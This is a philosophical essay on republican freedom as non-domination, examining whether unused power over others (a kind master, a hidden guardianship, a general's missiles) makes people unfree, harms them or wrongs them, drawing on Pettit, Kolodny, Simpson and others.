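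Pettit would say that she dominates you if she could call in the loan to punish you for, say, opposing her at a public meeting. Losing your home is not one of the trivial penalties he thinks people can live with. His answer might change if everyone in town would shun her for calling in the loan and the prospect of this would plainly stop her. Otherwise Pettit would presumably want a law that let lenders demand early repayment only from borrowers who had missed payments.

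On the account in Kolodny's book, the lender has neither used her power nor endorsed it, so whether that power makes you her inferior depends on how you respond to it. If you never think about the loan, you are not beneath her on its account. If you lie awake over it, or feel grateful every month when she leaves it alone, you are, even though she would be mortified to hear of it. She might also rank above you for other reasons, perhaps because shopkeepers serve her first or councillors take her calls and not yours. If she sold the loan to a bank, Pettit could view your position in the same way, but Kolodny would have to look for individuals at the bank who stood above you.

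Kolodny's account explains why it seems unfair to accuse the neighbour of anything, but it is worse at explaining what a worried borrower is worried about. Suppose the neighbour has made the same loan to two café owners, and only one of them worries. Kolodny has to say that the worried owner is her inferior and the other is not. But the worried owner would surely complain about the contract, which the other owner has signed too. Kolodny could return to the simpler definition in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, on which one person's greater power can be enough to make another inferior. Both owners would then have the same complaint, so long as nothing tempered the neighbour's power. But he would have to explain, as liberals ask Pettit to, why a power matters if its holder will certainly never use it.

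Wilson suggests that the owners might also want reassurance. He thinks people value equal relationships partly because treating one another as equals assures each of them that the others will not try to subordinate them. In any real town, the owners could not be sure what their neighbour intends, and she could reassure them by agreeing to a fairer contract. That would be a good reason to change the contract, but it does not apply if both owners already know for certain that she will never call in the loans.

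## Which possible interferences count

The woman who holds the café loans is clearly able to call them in, since she would only have to write a letter, but it is often less clear who is able to interfere with whom. Your neighbours could wreck your café tonight if enough of them decided to, and a passer-by with a kitchen knife could kill you on your way to work. If the ability to interfere with someone is enough to dominate them, republicans have to say whether these people have that ability. Even the kind master may not meet too high a standard for ability, while too low a standard would mean that everyone dominates everyone and no state could make anybody free.

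The chance that someone will interfere with you depends on two things:

chance of interference = chance that they try × chance that they succeed if they try

Carter and other liberals multiply the chance that someone will try to interfere by the chance that the attempt would succeed, while republicans look mainly at the chance of success. Suppose a kind master has a one in a thousand chance of trying to whip his slave this year, and would certainly succeed if he tried. Elsewhere, a vindictive man is certain to try to attack a woman he hates, but her locks and the police leave him a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. On these invented numbers, the slave and the woman are equally likely to suffer an attack, so a liberal would call them equally free in this respect. A republican would say that only the woman is free. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that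 republicans therefore ignore probability. They want protection that makes interference as unlikely as possible whatever the other person wishes.

Trying is easy to define for a master with a whip, but harder for people who would first need helpers or would have to overcome something in their own character.

### Groups that could gang up on you

When Kolodny complained that republicans leave no way to escape domination, he was drawing on an argument about groups. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, builds it from claims that Pettit himself makes. It runs roughly as follows:

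1. Anyone who is able to interfere with you dominates you, unless something outside their own will checks them.
2. The state is able to interfere with everyone.
3. Only the people can check the state from outside.
4. The people have this power together, not one by one, and they have it before they start to resist.
5. If the people have a power just because they could act together, so does any other group whose members could act together.
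6. Some of these groups could interfere with you, whatever the law says.
7. Only their members' self-restraint stops them, and self-restraint is not an outside check.
8. So some group always dominates you, and nobody is free.

Pettit needs the first premise because without it a master's kindness might be enough of a check. He needs the third and fourth because he relies on the people to stop the state from becoming a master. Simpson supports the fourth with an example of Pettit's, in which holiday-makers on a beach form a chain to pull out a swimmer whom none of them could save alone. If someone shouts "Can we save him?" before the chain has formed, the right answer is still yes. Similarly, three officials can together launch a missile that requires all of them to turn their keys at the same moment. Simpson thinks a people's power to overthrow its government is of this kind.

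The fifth premise adds a great many groups. Ten other people can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups, counting each person alone as a group, and twenty can form more than a million. Most of these groups could do you little harm, but one that could do more is enough for the argument. Hobbes observed that even the weakest can kill the strongest by "confederacy with others", so Simpson's conclusion applies to kings and generals too. An equal say in what the group does would not protect you either, since a gang can attack one of its own members.

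Pettit might answer that domination always needs a single dominator. Simpson takes from Kolodny a test for whether a single agent is able to interfere with you. The agent is able to if interference would follow were they to decide on it while everyone else's wishes stayed the same. The test sensibly assumes that the police still want to stop a burglar when we ask what the burglar can do.

To challenge Kolodny's test, Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. Suppose one master wants to attack and the other two refuse. Either of those two could make the attack possible by changing his mind, so by Kolodny's test each dominates the slave. If all three are kind, no single change of mind would lead to an attack, so by the same test nobody dominates him. Simpson finds this hard to believe, because the slave would still be wise to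 keep his masters happy, and only their goodwill protects him.

He makes the same point with a young Dalit, a man from the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. The man carries a knife and could fight off any one attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. The Dalit is plainly at the bystanders' mercy. Now suppose all the villagers have come to reject caste, and he draws his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and by the first premise convictions do not count.

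Kolodny's test is also a problem for Pettit's account of democracy. No single citizen's decision would bring down a government, so by this test the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates them all. Simpson therefore adds a test that lets the wishes of a whole group change together. By that test the people can control the state, but the three kind masters dominate their slave, and the people dominate each citizen. He thinks republicans can't use the group test for revolutions and the single-person test for gangs.

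### Whether a group is ready to act

Lovett and Pettit accept every premise except the fifth. In their view, people who could succeed by acting together are not always able to act together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a city park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby could overpower her, but none could do so alone. Suppose two of them would like to attack her and would gladly join forces. They still cannot do it if neither knows what the other wants, or if they don't know where and when to meet. They cannot easily find out, because anyone who proposed an attack to the wrong neighbour would risk becoming an outcast. Even if ten people live by the park and can form forty-five pairs, the jogger may have no reason to fear any of them.

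So besides sharing a wish, a group's members must all know that they share it and all know of a way to act on it. Lovett and Pettit call a group a "capable team" if its members would meet these conditions as soon as they formed the wish. Such a group dominates its potential victims even if it never forms the wish. The racists in Pettit's café are a capable team, but the customers in an ordinary café are not, even though they could also throw you out if they all somehow decided to.

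Simpson does not say whether his three masters meet these conditions. They dominate the slave if they dine together every night and a nod would be enough, but not if they have never met. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may still have reason to be careful in the second case, because the masters could so easily get together, but they describe this as reason to fear that a dominating power will come into existence. They add that the eyeball test applies only once someone has such a power, much as fading spots show that a child is over the measles only if she had measles.

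The same distinction supports Pettit's reply to Kolodny that the people can control the state without being able to pick on one citizen. Lovett and Pettit compare the people to customers in a boycott, who can act together for that purpose but not for others. In a healthy democracy, everyone knows that others will support people who protest against an unconstitutional government, and they remember from past protests what to do. The same people would condemn anyone who tried to turn the public against one harmless citizen. Lovett and Pettit concede that this may not be true where citizens fear their government or are indifferent to politics.

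Their reply works well for strangers but less well for people who know each other. The villagers around the well see one another every day and could act on a shared wish within a minute. They look like a capable team, so they may still dominate the Dalit even though they all now regard him as their equal. Republicans can appeal to the law in this case, because a village is not strong enough to defeat the national police. The law deters small groups that could easily coordinate, and groups large enough to defeat it usually can't coordinate. Armies are an exception because they are both large and well organised, but republicans have always worried about them.

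The would-be attacker in the park is a harder case. He can't find an accomplice because his neighbours would be appalled, so the check on him is external, but it consists of other people's decency. Simpson had already considered whether disapproval could protect people without making them depend on anyone's will. He answered that disapproval alone does not deter enough theft or murder, so people still depend on others to punish offenders. He replied to Lovett and Pettit in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). Moen argues in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2024) that a difficulty remains because the norms behind good institutions can change, which leaves people dependent on one another's wills.

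Lovett and Pettit seem to be right about ability, because everyone in a city could turn vicious overnight even if no person or group there had the power to make it happen. But Simpson seems to be right that the external checks on each of us consist largely of other people's self-restraint. A republican can accept both points and say that a free person may rely on the decency of many people, so long as no single person or organised group could take away her freedom if they chose to. This view still distinguishes the jogger from the slave, though it asks for less than independence from everyone's goodwill.

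### The general who kept his missiles

In 2003, the philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who, acting alone, keeps a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s. He keeps them out of nostalgia and maintains them in working order as a hobby. He threatens nobody, and he gives the missiles up at the end of the decade. In the example, Gaus has never heard of the general. Gaus grants that he was a little less secure in those years than he had thought, but he finds it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

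Pettit's answer about the mob that has never formed does not work here, because the general already has his missiles, knows he has them and keeps them ready. Pettit might reply that the general could hardly expect to start a nuclear war with impunity, but the prospect of retaliation deters only someone who cares whether he survives.

Lovett and Christopher McCammon exclude the general in another way. They hold that domination can arise only in a social relationship, where people consider what others may do when deciding how to act, and Gaus never had to consider the general. Bryan (2021) rejects this answer in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*. He argues that someone can dominate people by manipulating their options without their noticing, so watchfulness is a common symptom of domination and not a part of it. If Gaus had learned of the missiles, he would have had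 good reason to start watching the general.

Bryan accepts that the general makes people unfree, but he limits which threats count. The threat must come from what someone might intentionally do, so earthquakes don't count, and it must be serious enough to undermine a person's standing as a citizen. It must also be possible without a change in the laws of nature or in human psychology. The general's missiles meet all these conditions.

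He denies, however, that this refutes the republican theory, and treats such cases as tests of institutions. The general could keep his missiles because governments regulated weapons badly, the law was weakly enforced, and nobody kept track of old warheads. A country with good missile defences might be safe from him while its neighbour was not. So republicans can use the case to identify what needs fixing, including arms control, monitoring and cooperation between states.

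Bryan responds similarly to an economic example. The political theorist Paul Sagar points out that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, could sharply raise the price of oil at will, but he finds it implausible that this makes everyone in the world unfree. Bryan replies that unregulated global markets do leave people widely exposed to domination, and he would regulate them much more. He admits that this would limit something else republicans want, citizens' control of their state, because the more global rules settle in advance, the less each country's citizens can decide for themselves.

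This is sensible advice about missiles, but governments could reach it without appealing to freedom. Gaus had already granted that the general made him less secure, which is reason enough to take the missiles away. The claim about freedom adds something only if the general is certain never to launch them, and then it is hard to see why removing them would be urgent. Bryan's approach also gives governments little help in deciding which powers to address first. They could start with the powers that threaten the most important liberties, but if there were many of these, they would want to know how likely each was to do damage.

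### Choosing the possible worlds

Philosophers often describe robustness in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been. A person P is then free to do x on this condition:

P is free to do x if and only if, in every world in the set R, nobody would stop P from doing x if she tried.

R is the set of worlds relevant to a slave's freedom. If R contains only the actual world, a slave with a kind master is free to do whatever he would let her do, but she is not free to do those things if R also contains worlds in which he has turned against her.

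List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, use this idea to develop a position between liberalism and republicanism. They agree with republicans that freedom requires constraints to be absent from a range of possible worlds, and with liberals that constraints count whether or not they are justified. So, unlike Pettit, they think even a fairly sentenced prisoner is unfree, since she can properly ask what justifies her imprisonment, even if there is a good answer.

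They include only nearby worlds in R. As Moen explains, a world in which someone interferes with you is near if they would probably succeed if they tried, even if they are unlikely to try. So the world in which the kind master uses his whip is improbable but very near.

But many other disasters are just as near. Carter and Shnayderman imagine a man called Mark, whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. They take List and Valentini's explanation of why a slave is not free to take a nap, and replace the slave and his master with Mark and his wife. If the slave is unfree because his master could stop him, then Mark is unfree too, because his wife could stop him. By this reasoning, Mark is not free to do anything at all, since his death would prevent him from doing anything else.

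One might reply that the law allows a master to interfere with his slave but forbids Mark's wife from stabbing him. Carter and Shnayderman answer that the law also allows a great deal of minor interference. Mark's wife is allowed to get to the bathroom before him, and his neighbour is allowed to mow the lawn while Mark is trying to nap. If every permitted interference made Mark unfree, he would still have implausibly little freedom. This is a much milder problem than the possible stabbing, though, and someone who cared only about the basic liberties could ignore such minor interference.

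Carter and Shnayderman also object to how List and Valentini treat the US Patriot Act, which gave the government new powers after the attacks of September 2001. The act applies to Joe, a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and to Musa, a young Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. Carter and Shnayderman say that if mere possibility is what counts, the act makes both men equally unfree, although officials are far more likely to use it against Musa. Pettit faced a similar complaint about the bully who beats up only black children.

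Moen thinks that freedom as independence fails for a more general reason. To protect you in more possible worlds, the state has to stop other people from doing more things, and stopping them is interference. A theory that counts all interference as a loss of freedom therefore can't also require much protection for everyone. Perfect freedom on such a theory would be possible for Robinson Crusoe but not for two people living together. Republicans avoid the problem by not counting interference that people suitably control, but Moen objects that they do not say how wide the range R should be. Pettit wrote in 2012 that it is "discernible only on an intuitive, context-sensitive basis".

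The table shows how much each person's freedom to take a nap depends on which possible interferences count. It is based on the assumption that the police would normally catch Mark's wife if she stabbed him.

| Whose wishes may differ from how they are now? | Slave of one kind master | Slave of three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him | Mark, if any attack counts | Mark, if only attacks with impunity count |
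| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Any one person's | Unfree | Free | Unfree | Free |
| Any number of people's at once | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |

In the bottom row, the police and the courts might be on the side of Mark's wife, so Mark is unfree even if only attacks with impunity count. Republicans want to say that the slave of one kind master is unfree and Mark is free. They get both results only if they consider changes in one person's wishes at a time and count only attacks with impunity. Lovett and Pettit would also consider worlds in which a capable team forms a hostile wish, so the slave of three masters would be unfree if his masters were close friends.

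These choices are reasonable, but the idea of robustness alone doesn't require them. Republicans make them because they want to know whether someone's options depend on the will of a particular person or organised group. Requiring impunity also makes probability relevant again. Carter and Shnayderman point out that any crime might go unpunished, so if the mere possibility of escaping punishment counted as impunity, Mark would be unfree again. Impunity has to mean a good enough chance of escaping punishment. Pettit's eyeball test already allows for this, though he does not say exactly how much protection is enough.

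### Conscience, phobia and outside checks

Suppose three employers each have a clerk who criticises them in public. Adam would never dismiss his clerk for her opinions, because he thinks it wrong. Beth has often decided to dismiss hers, but each time she panics and cannot sign the letter. Carl wants to dismiss his, but a tribunal would reinstate her and fine him.

On Pettit's view, only Adam dominates his clerk. In a passage from 2012 that Simpson quotes, Pettit says that even someone who believes interference is wrong may come to prefer it, out of weakness or malice, and that this person's domination of others "can only be contained by external checks". A check must remove the option of interfering, replace it with one that has worse consequences for the person, or keep it from occurring to them. The tribunal is this kind of check on Carl. In a 2008 essay, Pettit also allowed that an obstacle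 inside the person could be enough, provided it disables them as a phobia does. That covers Beth, who would fail even if she tried.

This makes sense if ability depends on what would happen if a person tried. Now consider Dora, who finds the idea of sacking people for their opinions unthinkable. If she sat down to write the letter in a fit of temper, she would find that she could not go through with it. She differs from Adam, who has merely decided against it, but she has no phobia. If we imagine her without her convictions, she could sign the letter easily. But if we imagine Beth without her phobia, so could Beth. (The same difficulty arises with an AI whose makers built it never to want to interfere.)

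Pettit could answer that Beth's panic works against her will, whereas Dora's convictions are part of hers, so Dora's clerk depends on her employer's wishes in a way that Beth's clerk does not. This difference is real, but it has an odd result. A therapist might cure Beth in six weeks, while nothing may ever change Dora's mind, yet Pettit would say that Dora's clerk is the one who lacks freedom. Beth's clerk is also less independent than she seems, because Beth decides whether to see the therapist. Outside checks can fail too, as when a government abolishes the tribunal that restrains Carl. So Pettit can't distinguish the cases by how long the protection will last. He has to say that it matters in itself whether someone's protection comes from another person's will, and anyone who doubted this about the kind master will doubt it about Dora.

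Simpson rejects the demand for outside checks altogether. He imagines a society of saints who are wholly committed to respecting one another. Any large enough group of them could attack one of the others, and only their commitment stops them. Simpson thinks that if Pettit's demand implies that even these people are unfree, we should give it up. He concludes that people with strong enough inner restraint do not threaten anyone's freedom, and that a free society needs civic virtue as well as good institutions. Many earlier republicans believed this, following Machiavelli and Montesquieu.

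Simpson's view also has the problem that, if freedom requires only strong enough inner restraint, a sufficiently principled master would not make his slave unfree. Simpson can accept this because he is sympathetic to Kolodny's view that the slave's real complaint is about subordination. Republicans who want to keep the example of the kind master have to explain why it is safe to rely on the virtue of one's fellow citizens but not on the virtue of an owner. They can say that a citizen relies on many people, each of whom the others would restrain, while a slave relies on one man whom nobody would restrain. But this explanation works only for a society with enough decent people.

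### Equal power over each other

In nearly all the cases so far, one side is stronger than the other. Andreas Schmidt argues that two people can also dominate each other while having equal power, using private gun ownership as his example. If everyone in a town carries a gun, each resident can shoot any other, and nobody has more power than anyone else.

Equal power sometimes works as a check. Suppose two business partners each hold letters that would ruin the other. If one published, the other would publish too, so neither can use the letters with impunity. Guns are different because the person who shoots first may kill the other before they can shoot back. Someone who has drawn a gun can also give orders to someone whose gun is still in its holster. So giving both people guns increases the power each has over the other without reliably checking either.

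A republican still has to explain why guns are worse than kitchen knives. If the police catch most killers whatever weapon they use, neither weapon lets people kill with impunity. But a gun makes an attacker much more likely to succeed if he tries. He can shoot from a distance, overcome a stronger person, and act without the accomplices that the would-be attackers in the park could not find. This suggests republicans should care how easily people can interfere, as well as whether they would get away with it.

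Republicans and their critics also disagree about Schmidt's case. Kolodny would not object on grounds of rank, since no resident ranks above another. Gädeke would ask whether laws and customs supported the residents' power to shoot one another, and a liberal would ask how often they were likely to use it. If the town were certain to stay peaceful, a liberal would see no loss of freedom, but a republican would still have a reason to collect the guns. A resident who enjoyed target shooting could then fairly ask what she gained by giving up hers.

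## Whether unused power harms people, wrongs them or only endangers them

Residents of an armed town know that their neighbours could shoot them. It is harder to say what unused power does to people who do not know about it. Suppose a court clerk mixed up two files, and the court made Walter the legal guardian of his adult niece, Ruth. For twenty years he could have decided where she lived, stopped her from marrying and taken charge of her money. He read the order when it arrived, put it in a drawer and told no one. He would not have used his power whatever she did. Ruth ran her own life and suspected nothing until she found the order after Walter's death.

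Pettit would say that Ruth was unfree for all twenty years, since Walter knew of his power even though she did not. One can agree with Pettit and still ask whether Walter's power harmed Ruth, or whether anyone wronged her.

### What Ruth lost

The comparative account of harm compares Ruth's life with the life she would have had if the clerk had not mixed up the files. She would have lived in the same houses, married the same man and spent the same money. Power usually makes people worse off because they fear it, flatter its holder or give up plans that might annoy him, and the comparative account counts these effects as harm. Ruth did none of these things. She may be angry now and sleep badly for a month, but only because she found the order. If Walter had burned it on the last day of his life, she would have avoided this distress, though he would have had power over her for just as long.

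Compared with some alternatives, Walter's power even did Ruth good. The court might otherwise have appointed a greedy cousin who would have spent her savings. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, mentions a standard difficulty of this kind. If Ann shoots Beth, but Anna would have shot her otherwise, Beth is no worse off than she would have been, yet Ann seems to have harmed her. It is simplest to set the cousin aside and compare Ruth's life with one in which she had no guardian.

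If only pleasure and pain matter in a life, Ruth lost nothing. But some philosophers hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and people can fail to get what they want without knowing it. A woman who wants a faithful husband does not have one if he is having an affair she never discovers. If Ruth wanted to be nobody's ward, then for twenty years she did not get what she wanted. Philosophers have argued at length about whether a similar unmet wish, the wish to be safe, makes danger a harm in itself.

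### Whether danger is itself a harm

Bowen describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, and the chamber is empty. Philosophers call this a pure risk because it causes no injury and the victim doesn't know about it. If the risk alone harmed the housemate, perhaps Walter's power alone harmed Ruth.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that unwanted risks harm people. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Finkelstein holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding such risks, so anyone who exposes them to one makes them worse off. She means objective risk, which depends on how often acts of that kind lead to injury, not on what anyone believes. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, also defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, while admitting that it is widely unpopular.

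The legal philosopher John Oberdiek bases the harm on autonomy instead. In his view, people need a good range of acceptable options to direct their own lives, and risks narrow that range. For example, someone who lays a trap on a path takes away other people's option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever goes that way.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that someone who deliberately endangers another person in order to injure her, without her consent, treats her as a target and so damages her interest in dignity. Placani counts this as a harm as well as a wrong, whether or not the attempt succeeds. She thinks that explaining the harm by lost options overlooks what matters in the worst cases. Someone narrowly missed by a bullet would complain that somebody had tried to kill her, rather than that she had lost the option of stepping to the left. Shooting at a person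 in a coma is still serious, even though she has no such options to lose.

Bowen denies that any of these accounts shows that risk is harmful. In one of his arguments, someone exposes one woman to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock. Suppose the shock does 100 units of harm and the risk of it does harm in proportion to its probability, so that the two risks do 50 and 25 units. If both women then get the shock, the first suffers 150 units of harm in total and the second 125. But it is hard to believe that the first is worse off when both have suffered the same shock, especially if the danger came from lightning rather than a person.

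Finkelstein answers that when the injury happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk. Both women then suffer 100 in total, but Bowen finds another problem:

| | Woman with a 50% chance | Woman with a 25% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm if she escapes the shock | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm if she gets the shock | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes | 50 | 75 |

The same shock now does more harm to the woman who was less likely to get it. Bowen also sees no good reason why a risk should still count as a harm only when the injury does not happen.

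His argument seems strong, but these accounts would do little to help republicans even if he were wrong. Suppose that the harm of a risk is proportional to its probability, and that losing control of her life would have harmed Ruth by 1,000 units. If Walter had a one in ten chance of using the order, the risk would have harmed her by 100. If he had a one in a million chance, it would have harmed her by 0.001, and if he was certain never to use it, she would not have been harmed at all. But Pettit's complaint about Walter's power is the same in all three cases. He grants that people have more reason to worry as interference becomes more likely, but he treats that as a separate concern.

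Rowe and his critic Stefánsson disagree about whether risk itself harms people, but they agree about the last of these cases. Rowe imagines a machine that draws one of twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at a man on a park bench if the ball is number 13. The man does not know the gun is there. Suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, can tell that number 13 will not come up. Someone looking after the man's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does no harm. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that objective probability is the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have if she knew all the relevant facts. If the predictor is certain that number 13 will not come up, its probability is zero and there is no risk. Stefánsson can therefore say that real risks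 harm people, even people who never learn of them, but he cannot say this about Walter's power if the facts already settled that he would never use it.

Oberdiek's account does not obviously help Ruth either. A trap catches anyone who steps on it, so a trap on a path makes that path a worse option whether or not anyone takes it. If Walter would have used the order to stop Ruth from marrying a man he disliked, the order would have worked like a trap. But he would not have used it whatever she did, so it made none of her options worse.

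Placani's account depends least on probability. She thinks that a gunman damages his victim's dignity even if someone knows that the bullet will miss. But she also says that violating someone's dignity requires a wrongful act. She limits her argument to people who aim at harm, and Walter did not aim at anything.

The debate about risk helps republicans in one way. Bowen argues that people normally want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid injuries, and that missing out on something they want only as a means to something else does not harm them. A skier who wants snow in the mountains, for example, gains nothing from a snowfall if he never goes skiing. Bowen tests the argument by imagining someone who would receive enough compensation for an injury that she does not mind whether she suffers it. It would be puzzling if she still minded the risk, with no anxiety to explain it.

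The same test gives a different result for power. Suppose a slave would be compensated so well whenever her master interfered with her that she did not mind the interference. It would still make sense for her to want not to belong to him. Many people want to be their own masters for its own sake, so a desire theory of well-being can count Walter's guardianship of Ruth as a harm to her even if he was certain never to use his power. It does not matter that she never thought about guardians, so long as she would have said she did not want one. But on this theory, a ward who liked the idea of having a guardian would suffer no harm. Republicans would be reluctant to rely on such a theory, because it makes the harm depend on the victim's attitude, as Hobbes made a prisoner's freedom depend on whether he wanted to leave.

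### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Rowe changes the example of Russian roulette so that there is no danger. Beth loads what she thinks is a live bullet, aims at Adam and pulls the trigger, but the bullet is a blank. She could not have shot him, and he never finds out, yet she has plainly wronged him. So people can wrong others without even endangering them. Perhaps Walter wronged Ruth in this way.

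The best-known example of a harmless wrong comes from Arthur Ripstein's article "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006). While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, and you may never know, but he has wronged you. Ripstein argues that you are entitled to decide what your home is for, and the stranger used it for his own purposes without asking you. Ripstein thinks the state may forbid such conduct because it violates people's independence from one another, and need not show that the conduct harms anyone.

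This explains a harmless act, but Walter only had the ability to act. To see whether Ripstein's idea extends that far, consider three people who could all get into your home while you are out:

- A neighbour secretly copied your key while you were at a party.
- A friend still has the key you lent her last summer, which you have both stopped thinking about.
- A locksmith down the road can open any lock in town.

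A neighbour, a friend and a locksmith are equally able to enter your home, but none of them ever will. The neighbour has wronged you, because he did something with your key that only you had the right to permit. The friend has not wronged you yet, but she would if she refused to return your key when you asked, or if she remembered she had it and decided to keep it without telling you. The locksmith has not wronged you at all. Whether they wrong you depends on how they got the ability to enter and what they have done about it since, so the ability alone does not seem to be a wrong.

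A republican might reply that Ripstein's reason for condemning the nap is broader than the example. If people are entitled to be independent of one another, it already seems bad that a stranger *could* nap in your bed whenever he liked, with nobody to stop him. Pettit notes that Kolodny groups Kantians, especially as Ripstein interprets them, with republicans. But the republican's reply seems to show only that people have a claim to laws that keep strangers out. Someone who lives without such laws can complain about their absence, but a stranger who stays out of her home has done nothing to her.

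Calling Walter's silence disrespectful does not show that he wronged Ruth. If he disrespected her by keeping the order, it was because he owed it to her to give it up, and that still needs an argument. Bowen similarly argues against Placani that endangering people is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to, so the disrespect cannot explain why we owe it.

Some writers on criminal law also criticize Ripstein's principle. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* considers three proposed limits on what the state may make a crime: that the conduct must be harmful, that the ban must prevent harm, or that the conduct must wrongfully interfere with other people's sovereignty. It rejects all three as principles but grants that each contains part of the truth. The first two differ in a case like private explosives, which a government can ban to save lives even though most people who kept them would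 never hurt anyone. It could abolish secret guardianships for the same reason. A law against holding some power therefore does not imply that everyone who holds it harms or wrongs the people under it.

### Goods that depend on what would happen

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit offers a more direct way to describe what Ruth lost. He argues that some goods, including friendship, require that a benefit would continue if circumstances changed. Suppose a man drives you to hospital, but would have left you on the pavement if there had been football on television. He has helped you, but he is not much of a friend. Respect is similar. People who respect you leave you alone in your own affairs, and would still do so if it became inconvenient or you became less likeable.

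On this view, Ruth benefited from Walter's leaving her alone, but lacked the security against interference that would have made this a robust good. The view can still fit the comparative account, because without the order Ruth would have been secure against her uncle whatever he wanted. If that security is part of a good life, she was worse off in one respect for twenty years, even though every day went exactly as it would have without the order. Her loss does not depend on how likely Walter was to use the order.

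Bowen's arithmetic is less of a problem for this view than it was for risk. It sounds wrong to say that lightning harmed one woman more than another because she had been in greater danger. But if a master burns his slave's letters and a neighbour burns a free woman's, it does not sound wrong to say that the slave has suffered both the loss of her letters and having a master who was entitled to burn them.

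It is hard to explain how security that Ruth never needed could have made her life better. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people are better off simply because others are well disposed towards them. Bowen objects that it is unclear how other people's dispositions in themselves affect someone's well-being, unless she has valuable relationships with them. Bowen is writing about risk, not Pettit's book, but his objection also applies to it. It matters a great deal to you whether your closest friend would drive you to hospital, but it is not obvious that your life is going better because a stranger you will never meet would do the same.

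Pettit could answer that he is concerned with Walter's legal protection, not his feelings, but this leaves open whether lacking such protection harms a person. Suppose an insurance company took Ruth's premiums for twenty years but by mistake never covered her house against fire, and the house never caught fire. She should get her premiums back, since she paid for something she did not receive, but it is difficult to say how her life went worse apart from the money. Republicans have to show that lacking protection against a guardian is bad for a person even if the guardian never interferes, in the way that lacking a friend is bad.

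The comparison with friendship also helps defend Walter against Pettit's criticism. Walter would have left Ruth alone even if she had been rude to him, married badly or spent all her money on horses, so in those ways he was as steady as a good friend. He would have interfered only if he had changed his mind, and friends can change their minds too. Nobody thinks a friendship is defective because the friend could end it, and it would hardly be a friendship if a court would fine him for ending it. So Pettit needs another reason for saying that Walter's restraint should not have depended on his own wishes.

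He reasonably replies that friendship is something people give, whereas Ruth was entitled to run her own life, and no one should have to rely on another person's favour for what is already theirs. This seems to me to describe her complaint correctly. But the complaint is about what Walter or the court owed her, so it gives much better support to the claim that someone wronged her than to the claim that her life went worse.

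### Who is to blame when the powerful person has done nothing

Walter did not ask to be Ruth's guardian. If he had forged medical reports to get the order, he would have wronged her on the day the court granted it, even if he wanted only the satisfaction of having power over her. Placani describes a man who puts obstacles on a race course to make the race more exciting. He means to make it more dangerous, but he would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Similarly, someone can seek power over another person without meaning to use it, and that person may still object.

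In the original case, Walter's fault is that he kept the power. Placani calls an action wrongful if, on the balance of reasons, one ought not to do it. By that standard, Walter acted wrongly in leaving the order in the drawer, since he had no good reason to keep it and could probably have ended it with one letter to the court. It is also fair to say that he wronged Ruth in particular, because the order concerned her life and by hiding it he kept her from challenging it.

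How much he is to blame depends on what he was thinking. He might have believed that the order had no legal force, or forgotten about it within a week. It also depends on what the court would have done if he had written to it. If it would have replaced him with the greedy cousin, he was right to stay on as guardian. Gheaus makes a similar point about parents, who cannot simply give up their power as a slaveholder can.

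Even then, Walter could have limited his power by telling Ruth about the order and signing an agreement not to act on it without her consent. She had the most reason to decide whether to fight the order, and she could not decide that without knowing about it. Someone who cared only about her peace of mind might still have advised him to keep quiet, because the news might have frightened her.

Some powers are impossible to give up. The muscular man in Friedman's example cannot give up his strength, and it would be absurd to blame him for having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination gives the social example of a man who rejects his society's patriarchy. If courts there believe men more readily than women, he may still dominate women, because his word would count for more than theirs. He did nothing to acquire this advantage and cannot renounce it, since judges would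 go on believing him. He can refuse to exploit it, speak up for women whom the courts ignore and support reform. If he has done what he reasonably can, a woman in his town has good reason to resent the courts but not him.

According to the encyclopedia entry, dominated people typically have cause to resent either the dominator or the institutions that dominate them or make domination possible, so it allows for complaints against both Walter and the court. Ruth could have asked Walter to give up the order, or to explain why he did not. Her complaint against the court is that it took away an adult's rights without hearing from her, and that nobody checked the order in twenty years. She could make that complaint even if Walter had been too ill to read his post, and she can still make it now that he is dead.

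It is harder to decide whom a complaint should be directed at when a power depends on small contributions from many people. The encyclopedia retells Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. He obeys the regime and also helps it keep his customers obedient. They could fairly wish he had left the window empty, but it would be harsh to hold him responsible for the government's power over them, especially if he would have lost his shop. The more he would have lost by refusing, and the less difference his refusal would have made, the more their complaint should be directed at those who run the system.

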